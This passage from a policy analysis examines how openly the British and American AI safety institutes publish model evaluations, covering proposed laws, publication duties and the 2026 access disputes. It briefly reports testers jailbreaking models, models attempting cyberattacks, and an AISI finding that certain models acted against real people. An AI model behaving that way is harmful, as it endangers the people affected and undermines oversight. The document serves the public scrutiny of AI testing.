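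Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a comprehensive AI bill on September 14. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee points out that AISI has no statutory power and that regulators can't test a system before its release or block the release. The committee wants a single AI regulator that can do both. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body could know enough about every industry, from healthcare to legal services. The government's reply was due by November 14.

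Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His main legal proposal was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that the plans included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any reporting duty might fall only on an incident's victims, such as operators of essential services.

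In November what appears to be Byrne's committee under a new name published *Guardrails for Growth*. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's release. AISI would supply the technical evidence. The committee lists ten weaknesses in the present system, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and of any legal power to get access to models. The list doesn't include the lack of a duty on AISI to publish its findings, though the committee thinks the public is entitled to know what evidence the limits are based on. An institute or regulator with all the powers the committee finds missing could still keep most of its results private.

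### The American bills

Congress has had several bills that would put CAISI into law or change who tests models. It hasn't passed any of them.

| Bill | Latest known step | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Introduced February 26, 2026 | Put CAISI into law and develop voluntary standards and tests |
| American Leadership in AI Act | In committee since April 27, 2026 | Establish CAISI by law within NIST |
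| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | House Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 | Put CAISI into law and continue voluntary testing |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Make developers publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review |
| American AI Security Act (House) | Introduced November 10, 2026 | Require an NSA review before a model's release |

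The third bill has got furthest, and the dates come from AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker run by the American Institute of Physics. The text drafted two days before its introduction, US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), deals with publication and secrecy as follows:

- The centre's director "may" publish any evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate".
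- Anything a developer gives the centre for its work is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The centre can't make it public without the developer's consent, and no federal or state body can use it to regulate the company's related activity.
- Every year the Commerce Secretary reports to one committee in each house on the centre's budget and goals, gaps in its staff, new capabilities that affect national security, and how American systems compare with those of foreign adversaries.

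The secretary could write that annual report without mentioning any test of an American model. The draft doesn't require a list of evaluations or the number of weaknesses found or repaired. It allows classified evaluations but doesn't provide for a classified annex, a secret supplement that agencies often use to give committees information they can't publish.

The confidentiality clause relies on the third exemption in the freedom of information law, which covers material that another statute keeps secret. Officials therefore wouldn't have to show that a document contained a trade secret, or even that its release would hurt the company. The clause covers information "shared with or provided to" the director. CAISI could argue that this doesn't include a score it measured itself, but the developer could reply that the score reveals properties of an unreleased model it provided. The bill doesn't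 settle this, and a cautious director would probably ask the developer for consent.

The director could publish everything about a Chinese model downloaded from Hugging Face, because its developer has provided nothing to CAISI directly. The bill would thus write the existing difference into law, although its list of duties is more even-handed than CAISI's present instructions. The centre would have to evaluate frontier systems from both the United States and foreign adversaries, and look for security flaws in AI systems generally, not only in adversaries' products.

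The committee approved the bill without settling the budget. The June draft authorised $20 million a year, while an earlier discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed $100 million. According to Roll Call (2026), Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed.

That discussion draft, the *Great American AI Act*, became 11 separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would put most of the duties on developers. Its sponsors' June draft had CAISI certify private "independent verification organizations", which would check whether developers followed their own safety plans and "report their audits to CAISI", according to the summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. This would give CAISI much more information about American models without requiring it to publish more. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17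 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), though Obernolte hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December.

The American AI Security Act is the only bill in the table that would have the government examine every covered model before release. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each model for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. They generally couldn't release the model until they had followed the NSA's recommendations, unless the agency missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* mentions no duty to publish the results. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wrote the bill, also introduced one to bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Together, the bills would give the public a clear official signal about Chinese models but perhaps none about American ones.

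All of these bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. So far, Budd and Khanna have had to ask about CAISI's reported halt by letter, but a committee chair can usually issue a subpoena, which officials find harder to ignore. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST. In October she released principles for AI regulation that include a federal testing role (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

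### Laws that put the duty elsewhere

Some American states require developers to publish safety information themselves, rather than relying on the institutes to do it. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, the largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious incidents to the state, which is to publish only anonymised summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

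Under the California rule, the public could learn that an outside body had tested a model, but the company still writes the summary, as Anthropic did for its work with the two institutes in 2025. The state laws may not last. Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

The European Union has the strongest power to get access to models. Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to test general-purpose models itself, for instance to investigate a serious risk. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers any model sold in the EU, whether its developer is American, Chinese or European. But Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds,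 and officials must protect trade secrets under the act. A legislature that wants the results published has to ask for that separately.

### What a workable duty would contain

The first requirement is a list of every evaluation of a released model, giving the model's name and version, the dates, the subjects tested, whether the safeguards were on and the main result of each test. Such a list would have shown what CAISI's "more than 40" evaluations were. It would also discourage officials from skipping a test to avoid an awkward report, because readers could see if nobody had tested the safeguards.

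The deadline should run from the model's public release, so that companies don't have to reveal unfinished products. Most of the institutes' reports on new models have appeared within five weeks of release, so six weeks would be realistic for a summary, and the full report could follow. If the developer hadn't yet repaired a serious weakness, the institute could wait longer, but only until a fixed date, as in coordinated disclosure.

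A redaction rule should let the institute leave out attack methods, private test questions and documents supplied in confidence, but not a released model's name or overall result. California lets developers cut trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but they must describe what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. An institute could follow the same rule and send the uncut version to legislators cleared to read it, such as those on Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee or the congressional intelligence committees. The law would still need to set minimum contents for the public summary, because officials could otherwise move everything inconvenient into the secret version.

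Developers should have a right of appeal because testers make mistakes, such as the apparent misprint in the o1 summary. A company could have two weeks to read the draft, correct errors and object to the release of confidential material. Somebody independent would settle any disagreement. In Britain that could be the Information Commissioner, who already rules on disputes about commercial secrecy. American companies can sue an agency to stop it releasing their confidential information, but a lawsuit could last longer than the model stays on sale, so the institute should publish the undisputed parts on time.

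A law requiring publication would help guard against political pressure, because a White House official who wanted to stop a report would have to ask CAISI to break the law or find an exception in it. The law could allow a minister or cabinet secretary to delay a report for national security, provided that he or she gave the relevant committee a signed explanation. Under such a law, the reported halt of June 2026 would have left a written record in Congress, and nobody would have had to rely on unnamed sources.

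Equal treatment means using the same trigger, form and notice for home and foreign developers. Z.ai would get two weeks to correct errors in a draft, just as OpenAI would. An American model used for comparison would be named, and its safeguards and capability results would both appear. The one justified difference is a shorter wait for repairs to open-weight models, since repairs can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

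### Would companies stop cooperating?

The main objection is that developers would stop handing over unreleased models. The confidentiality clause in the House bill suggests that its drafters took this risk seriously.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept cooperating after published reports that testers had jailbroken their models. But the companies may have agreed to publication in advance, or thought they could refuse it next time. A law would take that choice away, so their past cooperation is an imperfect guide to how they would respond to one.

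Britain also faces a greater risk that companies will refuse testing. An American company that refused its own government would have to consider its federal contracts, but it has much less to lose by refusing AISI. A British duty to publish the results of every test might give companies another reason to exclude AISI.

The duty could at first apply only to products on public sale, tested in the form customers get. This would limit the damage, since the institutes can buy access to most of these products themselves. Results from early access would stay under the present arrangements, except that the institute would have to list the test once the model came out. Developers could still show the institutes unfinished models in confidence.

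The other way is to make access compulsory, as the two British committees want and the European Union already does. A company that wanted to punish an institute for publishing by refusing the next test would then have to keep the model out of that country. Few companies would give up the American market or the EU's 27 countries over a critical report. Britain's market is smaller, and Washington could still order an American company not to comply.

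## How far do access and mandate explain the difference?

How much a duty to publish would change depends on why the institutes withhold results now. If CAISI publishes little about American models because it fears losing access to the next one, compulsory access would remove that fear. If it publishes little because of its instructions, compulsory access would only give it more results to withhold.

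### Five explanations and what each predicts

Access dependence is an evaluator's need for continued cooperation from the developers whose models it judges. If it affects what the institutes publish, they will be frank about models they can download and cautious about companies whose unreleased models they want to see. AISI should also be more cautious than CAISI, because an American company that refuses access risks less by annoying the British government than by annoying its own.

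An institute's political mandate is what ministers and officials tell it to do. CAISI is instructed to help American companies and to look for faults in adversaries' systems. If those instructions decide what it publishes, its output should have changed when the government changed in 2025, and it should treat models according to their developers' nationality, regardless of how it obtained them. AISI's ministers promised to test models "wherever they come from", so on the same assumption it should treat models roughly evenly, though it might be more lenient towards Google DeepMind.

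Confidentiality terms would stop an institute from publishing anything it learned under an agreement, including flattering results. They shouldn't restrict what it publishes about a product it downloaded or bought like any other customer.

If the secrecy came from real security concerns, both institutes would be most secretive about the most dangerous models, whoever built them. They would also have become more secretive in 2026, when models became able to attack company networks by themselves.

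The models also differ. The leading Chinese ones are mostly open-weight, so they are easy to test, and their developers can't fix the copies people already have. Their safeguards may also be weaker. An unbiased institute might therefore publish more reports on Chinese models, and harsher ones, but it would write about American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss in the same way.

CAISI's small budget explains why it publishes fewer reports than AISI, but not why nearly all of CAISI's full reports are about Chinese models.

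### Six comparisons

In the table, "Yes" means the public record fits the prediction, "No" means it doesn't, and "Unclear" means the answer depends on contracts the public can't read.

| Comparison | Access dependence | Mandate | Confidentiality | Security | Model differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on American models, before and after June 2025 | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
| CAISI and AISI on the same American models in 2026 | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
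| AISI on American firms and on Google DeepMind | No | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly |
| CAISI on Chinese and American models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AISI on Chinese and American models | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| CAISI before and after the June 2026 halt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The contrast between CAISI's reports on Chinese models and its near-silence on American ones gets the most attention, but it does little to separate the five explanations because all of them predict at least some of it. CAISI's treatment of gpt-oss is more useful. CAISI could have written a full report on gpt-oss without anyone's consent, as it did on DeepSeek's models, but it used gpt-oss only for comparison. Confidentiality and model differences can't explain that choice. Access dependence still can, because OpenAI might have responded to a harsh report on gpt-oss by holding back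 its next closed model.

The effects of access and mandate are easier to separate by comparing the two institutes on the same American models. In 2026 AISI published findings on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, while CAISI published no full report on any of them. The models were equally dangerous in both countries, so neither security nor differences between models can explain why AISI published and CAISI didn't. An unclassified hacking score from CAISI would have given criminals little information that AISI hadn't already published. If depending on the companies for access discouraged publication, AISI should have published less than CAISI, because it had less leverage over them.

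The remaining explanations are mandate and possibly contracts, since CAISI may have accepted stricter terms than AISI did. The mandate could itself have led to any stricter terms, because a body ordered to help industry has less reason to bargain for the right to publish.

AISI may be freer than its legal position suggests because developers also gain from the relationship. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the policy writers Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests of unreleased models. A company that shut AISI out would lose expert testers paid for by British taxpayers. OpenAI seems to value government testers in the US too. In June 2026 it published a policy blueprint asking for more resources and responsibilities for CAISI, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

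The change in 2025 only partly supports the mandate as an explanation. CAISI's full reports on American models stopped after December 2024, before Lutnick's new instructions, and two reports in two months were too few to establish a pattern. AISI also stopped publishing findings on named models that December and didn't resume for eleven months. Lutnick's instructions didn't apply to the British institute, so something common to both may have caused the pause. Both may have moved to private work with developers, as they did in the summer of 2025, or the companies may have become less willing to see results published. The mandate better explains why AISI then went back to naming American models and CAISI didn't.

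AISI's output doesn't favour American companies, as it would if the institute's dependence on them for access shaped what it published. Judging by titles and summaries, the list kept by UK AISI has five entries about tests of named American models and two about named Chinese ones between the institute's renaming in February 2025 and late October 2026. The harshest findings were about American models. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary arrangement with OpenAI, so confidentiality didn't prevent it from publishing a result that OpenAI would have preferred not to see repeated.

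AISI's work shows the slant too. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. They disclosed that they had switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models in the comparison, and explained that this let them measure the models' full ability. But it also meant that only the Chinese developer could get a bad result on safeguards.

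AISI hasn't published a separate report on Gemini, which would be consistent with favouring the home developer. But it hasn't reported separately on Microsoft, Meta or xAI either, and Google's models may have set fewer hacking records. Dependence on Google can't by itself explain the missing report, because AISI depended on Anthropic and OpenAI in the same way and still criticised them.

The reported halt of June 2026 is the least useful comparison. CAISI was already publishing no full reports on American models, so the order could not reduce them, and its reports on Chinese models resumed within weeks. The Kimi K3 report leaves its American models unnamed, which fits growing security concerns, but the GLM-5.2 report names them.

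Mandate is the only explanation that fits every row at least partly, but it is also the easiest to fit to events afterwards, because almost any even-handed behaviour by AISI is consistent with "wherever they come from" and CAISI's list of tasks covers almost any report about a Chinese model. Neither mandate forbids publishing about anybody's models. CAISI's instructions give officials a reason to publish about Chinese models and no comparable reason to publish about American ones, and even Budd's plea for publication was mainly about Chinese models.

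### Did criticism cost AISI its access?

AISI's adverse reports of August and September 2026 are the best test so far of whether its dependence on companies for access affects what it publishes, because Anthropic and OpenAI could both have responded by withholding their next models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 16 | A minister tells the House of Lords that AISI had Mythos and Fable before their release |
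| August 4 | AISI reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after an AISI test |
| September 24 | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold models back from AISI |
| September 28 | AISI publishes its adverse finding on GPT-6 Astra |
| October 12 | The British government announces that AISI has its early access back |
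| October 23 | AISI publishes its follow-up on Mythos 5 |
| December 1 | AISI publishes hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI kept cooperating with AISI. AISI designed its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra after the July incident, so OpenAI kept the institute's access open at about the time AISI was publicly naming GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine weeks after the critical report on Astra, AISI published results for the next version, although it isn't clear whether it had access to that version before release.

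Anthropic's behaviour looks more suspicious. In June the British government told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's models. Four weeks after AISI's report on the July incident, Anthropic left the institute out of a major launch, which is what it would have done if it had wanted to punish AISI.

But ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, didn't have Mythos 5.1 either. It had only just started testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks, so it had no results that could have embarrassed Anthropic. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations, though TNW relied on the Financial Times and hadn't confirmed the story itself. ENISA is an imperfect comparison because it had never had AISI's privileges, but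 its case suggests that nationality decided who got the model.

The American government's part is fairly well established. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross runs. A British official confirmed Politico's story in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Anthropic had said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to widen access for domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

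Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to do as Washington asked. Chatham House noted that in June the government had barred all foreigners, including foreign staff at American companies, from two of Anthropic's models. After that, Anthropic was unlikely to defy the government for the sake of a British testing body.

The official who defended the request called it existing policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, and Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. But Washington's wish to go first predates AISI's criticism. RUSI pointed out that the executive order of June 2, two months before the August report, already provided for an exclusive government preview before any other trusted partner saw a model.

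Anthropic later gave AISI the model it had withheld. AISI's October experiments also covered Mythos 5.1 and required inside access that only Anthropic could provide, so within eight weeks of the launch the company was giving a critic deep access to the same product. This suggests that Anthropic did not want to end the relationship, though testing after release is less useful to AISI than testing before.

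Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report that Washington had reversed its position, which Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted nearly six weeks, a long time when developers release new models every few months.

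Retaliation by Anthropic can't be ruled out, but American policy explains more of what happened. TNW suggested watching whether the company's next frontier model reached AISI before release. The public record doesn't yet show whether it did. AISI's December report on monitoring used tests of an unreleased model, so some developer was still giving AISI early access, but the institute withheld the developer's name.

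### How much weight the cases can bear

AISI published three adverse reports on American models between August and October 2026, but publishing two of them took less courage than it seems. The July incident would probably have come out anyway, and the finding on GPT-6 Astra was public nearly three weeks before AISI's post. An institute loses little access by repeating bad news that a developer has probably disclosed itself.

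AISI still published the Astra post four days after Politico's story, when its future access was most in doubt. If fear of losing access had governed its decisions, it would have delayed the post. The October follow-up is better evidence against that explanation, because AISI chose to extend its experiments to models unrelated to the incident and reported that five of them had the same fault. By then, however, the government had already announced that AISI's access was safe.

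Capability findings can suit the developer, so they should be left out of any count of AISI's bold reports. Two of the five entries about American models on AISI's list are capability findings.

The greatest difficulty is that outsiders cannot tell which unpublished tests found faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AISI finds 20 serious faults in American models and publishes five, while CAISI publishes none. If CAISI also found 20 faults and decided independently whether to publish each one, at AISI's rate of one in four, the chance that it would publish none is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so publishing none would be strong evidence of a different policy. If CAISI found only two faults, the chance is 0.75^2, or about 56%, and publishing none would be almost no evidence of one.

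CAISI may have found few weaknesses, since the system cards that Transformer checked credited some to AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI has fewer staff and may spend more of its time on capabilities than on safeguards. Its private work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that it can find serious faults, but one success is little evidence of how often it has looked for them since.

### What insiders and critics say about pressure

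The insiders journalists have quoted describe orders about publication and about whom CAISI answers to, but none describes an official changing a finding. The Journal reported an order to stop publishing, and Transformer's two sources said testing was continuing as it had since the Biden administration. If both accounts are right, the pressure came after testing, in decisions about who would see the results.

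The Journal also reported that White House advisers, including David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of American models, whoever did the testing. Their warning was about testing rather than publishing, but officials who worry about delays are unlikely to demand more public reports on American products. Transformer attributes CAISI's problem mainly to a lack of influence. The centre played only a peripheral part in the government's decisions to block Mythos and Fable and to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the site that the United States should be able to do what AISI does.

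Staff at the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, have also lost a written protection. Until August 2026, the department's scientific integrity policy required its agencies to prevent anyone from suppressing, delaying or altering scientific findings for political purposes. According to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026), a revision dated August 19 left out that requirement. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, said the change "eliminates the guardrails against political interference". NPR's story is about the Census Bureau, and the revision came too late to explain the June halt. But the policy covers every agency in the department, so a CAISI researcher who objected to a similar order could no longer cite that protection.

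AISI's leaders have said nothing in public about pressure from developers. When its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that AISI hadn't had access to Mythos 5.1, he stressed its "trusted relationships" and noted that it had tested GPT-6 Astra. The Cabinet Office was also careful not to criticise Anthropic. A director who needs the companies' goodwill would write such a letter whether or not they had pressured him, so it is poor evidence either way. AISI's dependence on the companies for access does seem to affect how British officials talk about them, more than it affects AISI's reports.

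Ministers have other reasons to want AISI to look independent. Burnham has presented Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between nations on AI, which would be hard to claim if AISI criticised only Chinese models. Bloomberg's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called the return of access a win for Burnham. His minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. AISI's early access in the autumn of 2026 therefore seems to have depended on diplomacy far above the level of its researchers, and its reports may have had little to do with it.

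TNW collected reactions to the September episode from four outside observers, who disagreed about what it meant, though none blamed AISI's own reports for the loss of access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and wanted compulsory testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute saw it as the start of a trend and called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech.

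In the United States, critics worry more about politics and industry influence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions about AI testing "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Both make a reasonable case that findings could be muted, but neither cites an example.

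*Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that CAISI had the right focus and lacked only capacity. A defender of that focus could say that the two institutes are partners, so it makes sense for the small American centre to concentrate on Chinese models while the larger British one reports on American models, since the public would get reports on both.

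Neither institute has announced such a division of labour, and it would leave Americans relying on a foreign government for information about American products. It would also fail whenever the American government made AISI wait. AISI publishes about American models, but the American government kept it waiting for nearly six weeks in the autumn of 2026, while the American centre published no full report on any of those models.
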